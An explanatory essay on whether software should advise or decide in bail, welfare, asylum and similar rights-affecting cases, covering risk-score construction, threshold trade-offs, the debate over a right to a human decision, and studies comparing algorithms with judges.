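# Advisory and final authority for machines in decisions about fundamental rights

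## What is the difference between advising and deciding?

Courts and public agencies use software to help settle matters such as bail, welfare benefits, child protection and asylum. Some of this software only sorts papers, some scores people, and some produces the outcome itself. The usual rule is that a machine may advise but a human must decide. This rule distinguishes advisory authority from final authority. Advisory authority is the power to offer information, a score or a proposed outcome that someone else may reject. Final authority is the power to settle the matter, with an outcome that takes effect unless a further body, such as an appeal court, overturns it.

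A bail hearing shows the distinction. Suppose police arrest a man of thirty for theft. He has one earlier conviction and another case pending, and he missed a court date last year. A judge must decide whether he waits for his trial at home or in jail. In the United States, the default is release. The Supreme Court has called detention before trial the "carefully limited exception", and APPR (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, a US project on pretrial practice) quotes that phrase when it explains assessment tools. Software could be used in this hearing at any of five levels.

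1. It gathers the file. The judge reads the man's record on a screen and does everything else unaided.
2. It gives a risk score, a number or category for how likely he is to miss court or be rearrested.
3. It recommends detention, and the judge may refuse.
4. It decides, subject to human review on request. The man goes to jail on the software's order, and a judge looks at the order only if he asks.
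5. It decides finally, and no human can change the order.

Software that gathers information, scores cases or recommends decisions has advisory authority. If its order takes effect without a judge, it has final authority, even if the defendant can ask a human to review the order. A magistrate whose rulings can be appealed has final authority in the same sense, and a defendant who does not know he can appeal, or has no lawyer to do it, remains bound by the ruling. Software that only gathers the file can also affect the decision. If it omits the fact that the defendant was in hospital on the day he missed court, the judge may rule without knowing why he was absent.

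Risk assessment tools in American courts give judges scores and recommendations. The best-known tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). *The Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a leaflet from its developer, the Arnold Foundation, promises that the "final decision will always be made by a judge". Some courts limit the tool's role further. In Multnomah County, Oregon, judges use the score to set how closely staff will monitor a person released on conditions, not to choose between detention and release, according to Lovins and Magnuson (2026) in *Evidence to Move Forward*.

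A rights-affecting decision is a decision about one person that restricts or settles a fundamental right. Fundamental rights are those protected by constitutions and human rights treaties, and *From digital rights to international human rights*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, uses the term in the same way. Denying bail, for example, restricts liberty. Barring someone from answering the evidence restricts the right to a fair hearing, and taking a child into care restricts family life. Refusing an asylum claim can settle whether a person returns to the country they fled. Stopping the benefits of someone with no other income affects basic subsistence, and Langford's *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (2020) examines automation through the rights to social security and a fair trial. A parking fine falls outside the definition. A change in the general tax rate does too, because it is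 not a decision about one person.

### How a risk score is made

The PSA uses nine recorded facts about a person's age, current charge and history, and needs no interview. Each fact carries points, and there are separate scales for missed court dates and new arrests. Four facts count towards the missed-court scale. A pending charge, any earlier conviction and a missed court date more than two years old each add one point. A single missed date in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. The man in the example scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 out of a possible 7. The developers sorted the totals into six groups, merging totals whose outcomes they could not tell apart. Totals of three and four both fall in Group 4.

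*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, reports that the weights appear to come from logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating how much each fact shifts the odds of an outcome, with the results rounded to whole numbers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one criminal justice agency, Pennsylvania's parole board, that had used a more advanced machine-learning model for this purpose. The score a judge sees in a bail court is therefore usually a sum that a clerk could do on paper.

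Researchers can turn a group number into a probability by checking what happened to earlier people in the same group. Lovins and Magnuson did this for 7,077 people in Multnomah County whose cases had closed. In Group 4, 35.3% missed at least one court date and received a warrant for it. Lovins and Magnuson warn that the tool gives no actual probability for a single person. APPR prefers to give the likelihood of success, which here means that about 65% of people like this man turn up.

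Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the tool's prediction as *f*(X), where X stands for the recorded facts, and the judge's prediction as *g*(X, U, ε). U stands for things the database lacks, such as remorse, and ε for noise, such as fatigue or a misleading impression of the defendant's manner. Neither prediction is yet a decision, because a judge may also weigh things that are not forecasts, for instance deterrence or punishment when passing sentence.

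### Who chooses the threshold?

Acting on a score requires a threshold, the score above which officials treat a person as high risk. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a person whom the tool marks as high risk but who would have come to court. A false negative is a person whom it marks as low risk but who fails to appear. The Multnomah County figures show how the two trade off. Multiplying the size of each group by its rate of missed court gives roughly these counts:

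| Groups treated as high risk | People flagged | Flagged, and missed court | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 761 | 330 | 431 | 1,505 |
| 4 to 6 | 1,903 | 733 | 1,170 | 1,102 |
| 3 to 6 | 3,185 | 1,089 | 2,096 | 746 |

Lowering the threshold from Group 5 to Group 4 would catch 403 more people who missed court, but it would also flag 739 more who did not, or about 1.8 for each one caught. If Group 3 is included as well, that ratio rises to about 2.6. The man in the example goes from low risk in the first row to high risk in the second only because the threshold changed.

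(The counts are rough in another way: the county recommends closer monitoring for higher groups, so the rates partly reflect whatever that monitoring achieved.)

More data would not show which row is right. The answer depends on how bad it is to jail someone who would have come to court, compared with how bad it is for a hearing to collapse because the defendant stayed away. It also depends on what the flag triggers, since a threshold that seems sensible for requiring a weekly phone call may be indefensible for jailing someone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore call the choice "a normative rather than an empirical matter". Local officials make another normative choice when they draw up the grid that converts scores into recommended conditions. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025), a study of the PSA in New Mexico, notes that these grids differ from place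 to place. Two people with identical scores can therefore leave court under different conditions.

A score's calibration, the match between its predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, does depend on evidence. If a tool gives a set of people a 10% chance of missing court and about 10% of them miss it, the tool is well calibrated for those people. A tool that is well calibrated in one place can be poorly calibrated in another. In the New Mexico felony cases that Severson and colleagues analysed, 51.5% of people in the highest missed-court group failed to appear. In Multnomah County, Oregon, where the sample also included lesser charges, the figure was 43.2%. Displaying the New Mexico percentage in Multnomah County would overstate the risk by about eight points, even though people in the top group miss court far more often than people in the bottom group in both places. Even with the correct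 percentage, the court would still have to decide what to do with a person who has a 43% chance of missing court.

### Who signs, and whose view settles the outcome?

The judge in the example signs the order but may not have decided the case. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) provides a useful distinction for this problem, although it was written about companies and their managers, not software. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over the decision.

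In their model, a superior holds the right to choose, and a subordinate investigates and proposes. The superior learns enough to judge the options with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. An informed superior picks whatever she prefers. An uninformed superior accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, because overruling it blindly could lead to something worse. So the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose a judge has time to study one file in five, and the software has a usable recommendation for every file. The judge signs all five decisions, but the software's recommendation determines the four that the judge hasn't studied.

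In this model, rubber-stamping is the best an ill-informed superior can do, not a sign of laziness, and its causes include overload and urgency. Bail courts face both, since people usually appear within 24 to 36 hours of being booked into jail. The resulting harm depends on how closely the adviser's aims match the superior's. A tool built to predict missed court dates may do so accurately and still support an outcome that a judge with time to study the case would have rejected. Software is also worse than the model's subordinate in one respect. A subordinate who has learned nothing prefers to admit it, whereas a scoring tool will produce a number for any file with the right fields filled in.

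*Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, describes a plan in Nevada for a tool to advise on disputed unemployment benefit claims while a human referee decides them. The tool reads the hearing transcript and documents and recommends that the state approve, deny or modify the claim. The referee reviews the recommendation and either signs and issues the decision or revises it, in which case the agency investigates the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. Investigating disagreements could be a reasonable way to find faults in the tool, but it makes agreeing quicker and draws attention to disagreement. Five minutes is also little time to form an independent view of a contested hearing. The referee keeps all of the formal authority but probably has little influence over the outcome.

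A tool's influence is better measured by whether the order would have changed if the recommendation had been different and the case the same than by how often judges agree with the tool, because a judge may study the file and reach the same answer independently. Reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges often override risk tools. Some courts have tried to limit this influence directly. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a challenge to the use of a risk score in sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that such a score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely live under supervision in the community. This limit is harder to enforce than a signature requirement because it concerns the judge's reasoning.

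### Approving each decision, or watching over them

Human involvement can also differ in what happens when the human does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares the two possibilities to a gate and a switch. With a gate, the system issues no decision until a human acts. With a switch, it issues decisions by default, and a human monitoring them can stop or change one. A widely used ten-step scale of automation moves from a gate to a switch between steps five and six, though it doesn't mark the change. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at step six it allows the human a limited time to veto. If the judge is called away, the man in the example has no detention order against him under step five but is in jail under step six.

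Baum and Laux disagree that gates are safer, because a person who clicks "approve" on every case is a gate but protects nobody. A trained monitor with time and the power to intervene may do better. They also doubt that one person can do both jobs well, since a judge who must act for the process to run is part of what needs monitoring. Where only the judge is available, they suggest adding a second, independent person who looks for patterns across many cases.

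A monitor who checks orders before they take effect can still keep a defendant out of jail, while one who audits last week's orders can only improve later ones. People can also exert control in advance by setting the limits within which the system works, as officials do when they choose a threshold and revisit it in light of the results. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) bases a reform proposal on the same observation, arguing that a human inside each decision is not enough and that the law should secure human involvement before, after and above it.

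### Three forms of a right to a human decision

Many governments now endorse a "right to human decision" in their guidelines on AI. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among them. The paper distinguishes three proposals that go by this name.

Under a right to contest, the software may decide, and the person can then ask a human to review the outcome. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019 would have required a way to request human review of some automated decisions. The man in the example would already be in a cell when he argued for his release, and the reviewer would already know what the software had decided.

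With a right to opt out, the man can refuse the software and have a judge decide from the start. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, reads Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the best-known provision in this area, as on its face a right to opt out of decisions "based solely on automated processing". People with this right have to guess which decision-maker will treat them better. The right may also be worth little if they must wait two days for a judge when the software would decide at once.

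The strongest version excludes machines from certain decisions, whatever the person affected would prefer. The American right to a jury in criminal trials comes close to this. Huq reasons that if the Constitution forbids a judge to take the jury's place, it must also forbid a machine to do so. Exclusion protects people who would never think to object, but it also prevents defendants from choosing the software when they have good reason to fear the local judge more.

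All of these proposals assume that one can tell a human decision from a machine one, but Huq doubts that a purely machine decision exists. Engineers choose the type of model, officials and police produce the records it learns from, and other people maintain it afterwards. On this view, the demand for a human decision is about timing, because people want someone to consider their case after the computer has, or instead of it. An engineer's work on the model years earlier does little to meet that demand for a man waiting for bail.

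## What would people lose if a machine had the final word?

Suppose the bail software and the judge made the same number of mistakes, of the same kinds and about the same sorts of people. This assumption sets aside the empirical question of whether machines judge as accurately as people. A defendant who still wanted the judge would need a reason unrelated to his chances. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several such reasons. Some of these reasons would rule out letting software decide at all, while others would allow it as long as a human answered for the result or heard the appeal.

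### Who answers for the decision?

The most familiar argument is about blame:

1. When the state takes away someone's liberty or income, somebody must be able to give that person reasons, and must bear the blame if the decision was wrong.
2. Software cannot bear blame, because it has no career, reputation or conscience to lose.
3. Therefore software should not have the final word.

*AI useful to courts, but must never replace human judges*, an opinion piece in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, contrasts a judge, who signs a ruling and stands behind it, with an algorithm, which "produces an output and moves on".

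The conclusion doesn't follow, because the person who answers for a decision doesn't have to be the person who made it. A minister answers in parliament for thousands of benefit decisions she never saw. The officials who bought the bail software and chose its threshold could answer for its orders in the same way. Human judges also answer for less than the argument assumes, since American judges are generally immune from lawsuits for damages over their rulings.

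Answering for a system is still different from answering for a case. An official can tell the man in jail that the tool is right about most people, but that doesn't explain why he is there. If the tool is a points system, she can read him his four points and tell him why the county treats four as enough. She also needs the power to release him if that explanation is poor. An official with both the reasons and the power meets most of the argument's requirements. A judge who signs forty recommendations without reading them meets fewer, even though her name is on every order. She takes the blame in place of the people who made the choices.

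### Judges who could be judged

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend human judgment on grounds that would hold however good the technology became. They argue that because citizens in a democracy are equals, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves, so that judge and defendant could in principle change places. A juror can reflect that she might one day be on trial. A machine cannot be jailed or lose custody of a child, so it cannot judge a person as an equal, even if it never makes a mistake. They accept the odd implication that robots could serve as judges once they could also be defendants.

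Human judges do not easily change places with defendants either. A salaried judge is unlikely to be jailed for missing a court date on a theft charge. A judge who hears asylum claims is usually a citizen of the country she works in, so she cannot seek asylum there. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that judges only need to be subject to the law, however unlikely it is to be applied to them. But then the people behind the software may pass the test too. Officials who install a speed camera also have to drive past it, and legislators who let software decide bail could be arrested and have it decide theirs. If it is enough that the people who make a rule are subject to it, a machine may apply the rule.

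The argument is most persuasive for jury trials, its main example, where much of the purpose is to have citizens judged by other citizens. It has little force in asylum cases, although the stakes there are just as high. It gives a reason to prefer a human judge when judge and machine err equally often, but it doesn't establish how many more people a country may wrongly jail in order to keep human judges.

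### The fact that nobody foresaw

Reuben Binns, a researcher at Oxford, rests the case for human involvement on individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits. His *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) supports an argument along these lines:

1. A decision about a person should take account of whatever is relevant in that person's case.
2. A general model takes account only of the features that its designers chose in advance.
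3. Some cases turn on a feature that nobody foresaw.
4. In those cases the model wrongs the person, even if it makes no more errors overall than a human would.

A man who missed court because he was in hospital gets two points from the tool, the same as a man who overslept. A judge might hear about the hospital and dismiss it, and he could then complain that she weighed the fact badly. His complaint against the tool is that it could not consider the fact at all.

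Huq replies that where the law lays down a rule, such as an age limit, unforeseen facts are irrelevant by design, and a human reviewer would have to ignore them too. Where a missing fact does matter, he would add it to the data, because that helps everyone, while correcting decisions one at a time leaves the tool defective. Adding the fact works for hospital stays, which are common enough to record, but not for a fact that turns up only once.

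A better objection is that the second premise describes scoring tools, not machines in general. A large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can summarise, argue and draft, can read a hospital letter even if nobody designed a field for it. People can test whether it gives the letter proper weight. Individual justice is therefore a good argument against giving final authority to a nine-item score, but it cannot show that the decision-maker must be human.

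The argument is harder to answer when the system has taken in every fact and applied the law correctly, but the outcome is still unacceptable. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* uses "conscience" to mean the ability to recognise such an outcome and look for a lawful way round it. On this account, conscience rarely matters, but a case that seems routine can suddenly require it. Huq treats the related hope for mercy as a poor foundation for a right, since mercy is discretionary. That seems too quick, because a prisoner with no right to a pardon may still have a claim to put his request to someone who can grant one.

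### Being heard

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, trace the idea of being heard to two legal philosophers. Lon Fuller thought that what distinguishes a court is that the person affected can present proofs and reasoned arguments for a decision in his favour. Jeremy Waldron adds that law shows people respect by treating them as having their own view of how a norm applies to them. The argument against machines also needs the premise that only a being who can understand an argument can hear it. The Nation (2026) asserts this premise in saying that robot judges "are not deliberating; they're just computing". If so, a machine could reach the right result and still fail to treat the defendant with respect.

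Huq doubts that the law values taking part for its own sake. Even the American right to a lawyer of one's choice mostly protects the choice of someone else to do the talking. He also doubts that human hearings are dignified. In a crowded bail or welfare court, a powerful stranger may judge people within minutes, discuss their failings in public, or simply dislike them. A machine's indifference could be easier to bear. Huq suspects that the wish to deal with a human is close to an aesthetic preference and that the next generation may not share it.

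Huq's description of crowded courts is fair, and it shows that a human's presence is not enough, but a proper hearing may still have value. His prediction about the next generation doesn't settle much either, since people can get used to losing something valuable. Huq admits in a footnote that he has no complete answer to the claim that a state owes citizens a personal part in decisions about them, though he does not find that claim compelling.

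The argument still stands, but it depends on a premise about understanding that is disputed and may remain so. An LLM can take up a defendant's point, answer it and change its recommendation. People disagree about whether this counts as a hearing, because some think that hearing an argument consists in responding to it properly, while others think it requires a listener with a mind.

### Punishment in the public's name

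Chakravarti, a political scientist who studies juries, argues that the legitimacy of punishment depends on somebody accepting responsibility for it, and that jurors do so when they work through their doubts and still convict. A software tool can output an estimate of its uncertainty, but jurors have to work out what kind of uncertainty they have, and whether it calls for more discussion or means that the evidence falls short. They do this knowing that they may be about to hurt an innocent person. Since a machine cannot accept responsibility, its verdict would lack legitimacy however good its predictions were.

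A sceptic can say that the jurors' discomfort does nothing for the defendant. If it leads to better verdicts, the benefit is accuracy, which the opening assumption holds equal, and otherwise he still goes to prison. The history Chakravarti cites can also be used against her argument. She draws on the legal scholar James Whitman, who traces "reasonable doubt" to Christian jurors' fear of usurping God's judgment, and who thinks the unanimity rule gave them moral comfort by spreading responsibility among twelve people. Critics of automated decisions object to the same spreading of responsibility.

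The remaining argument is that a community should take responsibility for punishment by imposing it through members who know what they are doing. This is a serious argument about criminal verdicts, but it applies to far fewer decisions than people sometimes suppose, because most American convictions come from plea bargains and juries don't decide bail, asylum or benefits.

A different worry about legitimacy does apply to those decisions. Appleby (2026), in *Returning to the Human Judge in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, treats judges as key constitutional actors whom a legal system has to regulate and support. Part of what judges do is rule against the government. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* argues that AI judging mainly endangers this role, by threatening judicial independence and the separation of powers, and that the technical and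 ethical problems, including discrimination, can probably be solved. For example, a minister who dislikes how a thousand judges treat asylum claims must persuade them, replace them or change the law, but if one program decides the claims, changing a threshold or supplier might be enough.

A program whose updates are controlled by a ministry is not independent of the government, even if an elected legislature has authorised it and so given it as good a claim to authority as an appointed judge. Huq counts central control as an advantage because engineers can correct a biased tool everywhere at once, but that control also lets somebody introduce bias just as widely. This argument holds, but it is an argument against government control of the software, and control by an independent court would answer a good part of it.

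### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

Huq's article is the most systematic attempt to test whether any such argument supports a general right. He considers only state decisions that grant benefits or impose coercion, in areas with many cases and past data that allow prediction. This includes welfare claims and the predictive parts of bail and sentencing, but excludes many matters that now go to trial. He examines four possible grounds for the right: accuracy across the population, the interests of the person affected, defects in how the state reaches its decision, and wider effects on society.

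He rejects accuracy as a reason to give humans the final word, because evidence shows that machines usually make fewer errors on tasks both can perform. He takes the affected person's chance to supply missing information more seriously than their other interests. His example, borrowed from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious official investigated and found the error.

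Huq argues that we have to count all the cases before concluding that everyone in Taylor's position should be able to reach such an official, even if that seems obvious. A human who can reverse the machine will also reverse some correct decisions. Huq calls the people who were rightly refused but win on appeal the Elizabeth Taylors. Some people will appeal without good grounds, and money and education may predict who appeals better than merit does.

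Letting people appeal to a human reviewer may not reduce the total number of errors. Suppose a program refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Fifty of those 100 appeal, as do 200 of the 900 it rightly refused. If the reviewer decides 80% of the appeals in each group correctly, she reverses 40 wrongful refusals but also 40 correct ones. There are still 100 errors, and the agency has paid for 250 hearings.

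Until 2005, American federal judges had to follow sentencing guidelines, which Huq describes as a very elementary algorithm. The Supreme Court then made the guidelines advisory. Differences between judges grew sharply afterwards, almost doubling in some places, and some studies also found wider racial disparities. Huq grants that a disparity does not prove injustice, since that depends on the purpose of punishment. Still, the example gives reason to doubt that moving an algorithm from final to advisory authority always makes decisions fairer.

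Huq rejects the remaining grounds for a general right too. He answers the objection that machines do not give proper reasons by saying that the state often gives none. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, quotes Huq's examples in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*: street stops by police and the Supreme Court's refusals to hear appeals. Huq also finds no basis for such a right in the demand for individualised decisions or in concerns about social power.

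Huq instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. His use of "calibrated" also covers due process, privacy and equality. Inspectors would examine a tool's code and test its behaviour in use, and the remedy for a flawed tool would be a better one. He would bar machines from decisions where nothing measurable captures what matters, and from decisions that involve morally charged judgments.

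These exclusions narrow the dispute considerably. Many rights-affecting decisions, such as whether to take a child into care, are morally charged by any ordinary understanding, and there Huq and the defenders of human decisions largely agree. Where they disagree, his argument relies on counting all errors equally. In the invented example, 40 people got homes that the program had wrongly denied them and 40 got homes that they did not qualify for. Someone who thinks wrongly denying a home is much worse than wrongly granting one will consider the hearings well worth having. Huq is right that letting an Elizabeth through can do harm, since she may take a place from a needier applicant, but how to weigh that harm is a value judgment, just like the choice of a threshold.

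Huq's alternative also offers little to the person whose case is being decided. He holds that the main question for Taylor is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it was wrong about her. On that view, if the system is good, she has no complaint, even though she still has no home. A right to a good system and a right to have one's own case corrected protect different things, and the law could recognise both.

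### Is the preference for humans a prejudice?

Coglianese supports Huq and also expects that people may eventually claim a right to a machine decision where machines do better. He argues that people already prefer some services without humans, citing eBay's fully automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used it are more inclined to return than customers who never had a dispute. Someone who has waited years for an overworked agency might also prefer an automated government program.

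Woods is harsher in *Robophobia*, a term he defines as a bias against robots, algorithms and other non-human deciders. He argues that this bias harms people. In studies he cites, patients preferred a human provider even after hearing that the robot was more effective. Road deaths rarely make the news unless a self-driving car is involved. Woods concedes that badly designed algorithms can deepen racial inequality, that people sometimes trust machines too much, and that a warm doctor may be worth something to a patient. He insists that machines be compared with the human alternative rather than with perfection.

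The charge is damaging to anyone who wants human decisions because they assume humans are more accurate. It is weaker against the arguments above, which assume that humans and machines are equally accurate. A person who wants to be judged by fellow citizens has not made a mistake about error rates, and neither has a voter who would refuse to let an excellent algorithm choose the government. But people may cite dignity when they actually doubt the machine's competence, and experiments can help separate the two reasons.

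### What do people think is fair?

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments with American participants. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one story about a man called John Smith. The decision always went against him, and he was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum fifteen years for manslaughter. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that anyone could follow on a flowchart how much each factor had counted. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. If an algorithm was deciding, the hearing consisted of John speaking to a computer that transcribed his words.

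On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the algorithm's procedure 0.47 points less fair than the human's. The gap was about the same for a decision about a camera as for one about ten extra years in prison, which is surprising if it reflects a belief that grave moral judgments belong to humans. In another experiment, in March 2021, 5,086 people read only the bail story, and the gap was 0.58 points. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised ratings by about 0.3 points in both experiments. Neither clearly raised the human's ratings more than the algorithm's.

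Chen and colleagues conclude that courts could offset the gap in perceived fairness between human judges and algorithms, because an algorithm that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision scored about as well as a human who did neither. The comparison is uneven, since hearings make the algorithm look as fair as the judge only when the judge doesn't offer them. In the bail experiment, the gap was about 0.65 points when both held a hearing and 0.52 when neither did, and the difference between those two figures may be due to chance.

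The participants' other answers suggest why the gap exists. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, beliefs about whether the decider understood John's perspective for 12%, and beliefs about whether John felt able to voice his arguments for only 2%. These percentages are rough because the method relies on strong assumptions that nobody can check directly. They give Woods some support, because participants rated the algorithm lower on accuracy even though the story had called it highly accurate. They offer little evidence that people miss being heard by a human, though participants reading about John's case may care less about that than John would.

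Later experiments added software with only advisory authority, the arrangement that most laws favour. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, presented sentencing, bail and arbitration cases to 7,651 participants in two experiments. Giving a human final authority over an algorithm's recommendation closed the fairness gap. The researchers also compared thorough and brief human review, and a brief review was enough, according to a seminar notice, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

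Two other studies had similar results. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 264 participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges. They rated human–AI decisions much like human decisions, although a sample that small could miss a modest difference. *Fair governance with humans and machines*, by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, compared four levels of human involvement in policing, school admissions and refugee placement. Fully automated decisions scored lowest, and machine predictions with a lot of human involvement scored highest, ahead of humans working alone.

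The finding about brief review weakens the public's apparent support as evidence for the advisory rule, because it means that people respond to a judge's formal authority whether or not she exercises any real authority. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. A government that relied on ratings like these could satisfy most people by having a judge sign the machine's decisions without really reviewing them.

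### Which arguments need a human to decide?

Only role-reversibility and Chakravarti's argument about punishment require a human to decide the case itself. If an equal must judge the defendant, or members of the community must take responsibility for the punishment, it is not enough for an official to answer for the software afterwards. Both arguments are strongest for criminal verdicts. They extend fairly naturally to sentences, less naturally to bail, where the court has not yet found the defendant guilty, and barely to housing applications.

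Answerability requires a named person who can explain the particular outcome and undo it. That person need not have made the decision, and it may help if they didn't, since people are often slow to find fault with their own work. To protect independence, the institution must ensure that the government cannot change the software that judges its acts, which a human signature on each order would not do.

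Individual justice and the dignity of being heard fall in between. Both require that someone with the power to change the result consider what the person has to say, and on the stricter view of hearing, that someone must be human. An appeal can provide this, but only if it comes before the harm is done. An agency can keep paying a claimant's benefits until a human has heard her objection, so software could make the first decision there without much loss. For the man in the bail example, a hearing on Thursday cannot give back the three days he has spent in jail since Monday, and he might lose his job in that time. These two arguments therefore require a judge to make the first decision in his case.

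## Do machines judge more accurately than people?

The arguments about answerability, equality and being heard assumed that judge and machine make the same mistakes. Without that assumption, a defendant has good reason to prefer whichever is right more often, and which one is right more often depends on the task. A bail judge who estimates whether a man will come back to court is predicting an event, and if she releases him, the court's records will show whether she was right. A judge who decides which state's law governs a car accident is making a legal judgment. No later event will prove her right or wrong, so researchers need another standard, such as the text of the law or the ruling of a real court. Software that forecasts missed court dates well may be useless for interpreting a statute.

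### How well do risk scores predict?

The simplest measure of a forecast, the share of predictions that come true, can mislead. If fewer than 5% of a group will be rearrested, a tool that marks everyone as safe is right more than 95% of the time but identifies none of the people who will be rearrested. Researchers therefore usually report the AUC ("area under the curve"). If one person who missed court and one who turned up are picked at random, the AUC is the chance that the tool gave the higher score to the one who missed court, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Calculating the AUC doesn't require choosing a threshold. The rough Multnomah County counts given earlier produce an AUC of about 0.61 if the lowest two groups are treated as one.

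Dyevre and Shahvaroughi compile figures from earlier reviews. Six pretrial instruments had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73. They included the PSA and COMPAS, a commercial tool at the centre of a dispute about racial bias. Nine sentencing instruments ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range narrowed to between 0.57 and 0.75. Given two people with different outcomes, even a tool at the top of the pretrial range ranks them the wrong way round about one time in four.

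A tool that predicts rearrest well can still predict crime badly, because police never learn of many crimes and arrests depend partly on where officers patrol. Missed court dates are a safer test of accuracy because courts record them directly.

A tool can also wrongly flag people in one group more often than in another. Suppose police rearrest 50 of the 100 people in one group and 20 of the 100 in another. The tool flags 50 people in the first group, of whom police rearrest 30, and 20 in the second, of whom police rearrest 12. In both groups, police rearrest 60% of the people flagged. But among people who are not rearrested, the tool flags 20 of 50 (40%) in the first group and 8 of 80 (10%) in the second. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that no model can satisfy every measure of fairness at once unless the groups have the same underlying rate, which is rare. The same arithmetic applies to the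 predictions judges make, though they don't usually write them down.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Comparing software with judges is hard because researchers see outcomes only for the people judges released, which is known as the selective-labels problem. Suppose 100 men have the same score. A judge jails 40 of them because of things she noticed at the hearing and releases 60, of whom 12, or 20%, miss court. A researcher who wants to know what would have happened if software had released all 100 might assume that the jailed men would also have missed court 20% of the time, which adds 8 missed court dates. But if the judge noticed something real, the true rate among the jailed men might be 50%, which would add 20, and the researcher's assumption would make the software look better than it is.

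Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 with records of bail hearings in New York. Chance decided which judge heard a case, and some judges released many more people than others. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how similar defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions. Bail suited the comparison because the law allowed these judges to consider only what a defendant would do if released, and not other aims such as punishment.

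The researchers trained a machine-learning model on the same cases. Judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed more people at every level of risk, rather than only the next riskiest defendants. Judges were also too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones. In simulations, basing decisions on the model's predictions could cut crime, which here mostly meant missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could do this while reducing racial disparities. A second model, trained only to imitate the judges, also outperformed them, presumably because it applied their usual policy consistently.

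These gains are simulated, and the research model behind them is more complex than the points systems in most bail courts. Newer studies give less support for replacing judges altogether. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes was an improvement, but whether replacing all their decisions helped depended on how one weighed jail against crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the PSA's recommendations contained more errors, including more false positives, than the decisions of judges working alone. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied only 62 judges, but found that some outperformed an algorithm, apparently because they made better use of details such as aggravating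 circumstances.

In 2018, Dressel and Farid compared COMPAS, a tool that courts pay for, with members of the public recruited online. The participants read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend, and they did about as well as COMPAS. But they learned after each guess whether they had been right, and judges don't get feedback like that. When later researchers gave no feedback, people did considerably worse. Critics also pointed out that participants saw only a few relevant facts in a tidy format, while judges face police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner.

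Judges may use very little of the information available to them. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule with only two factors best matched the bail decisions of 75.5% of participants. Huq's claim that machines usually make fewer errors is plausible when a good model is compared with an average judge, but a court has to check whether it holds for its own tool and judges.

### A legal question with a right answer

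Experiments on legal judgment can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by giving a machine and a group of judges the same invented case. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, Spamann and Kloehn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant, and whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared its rulings with those of 31 judges. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the judges, while GPT-4o followed precedent regardless of sympathy, as law students had done in another version of the experiment.

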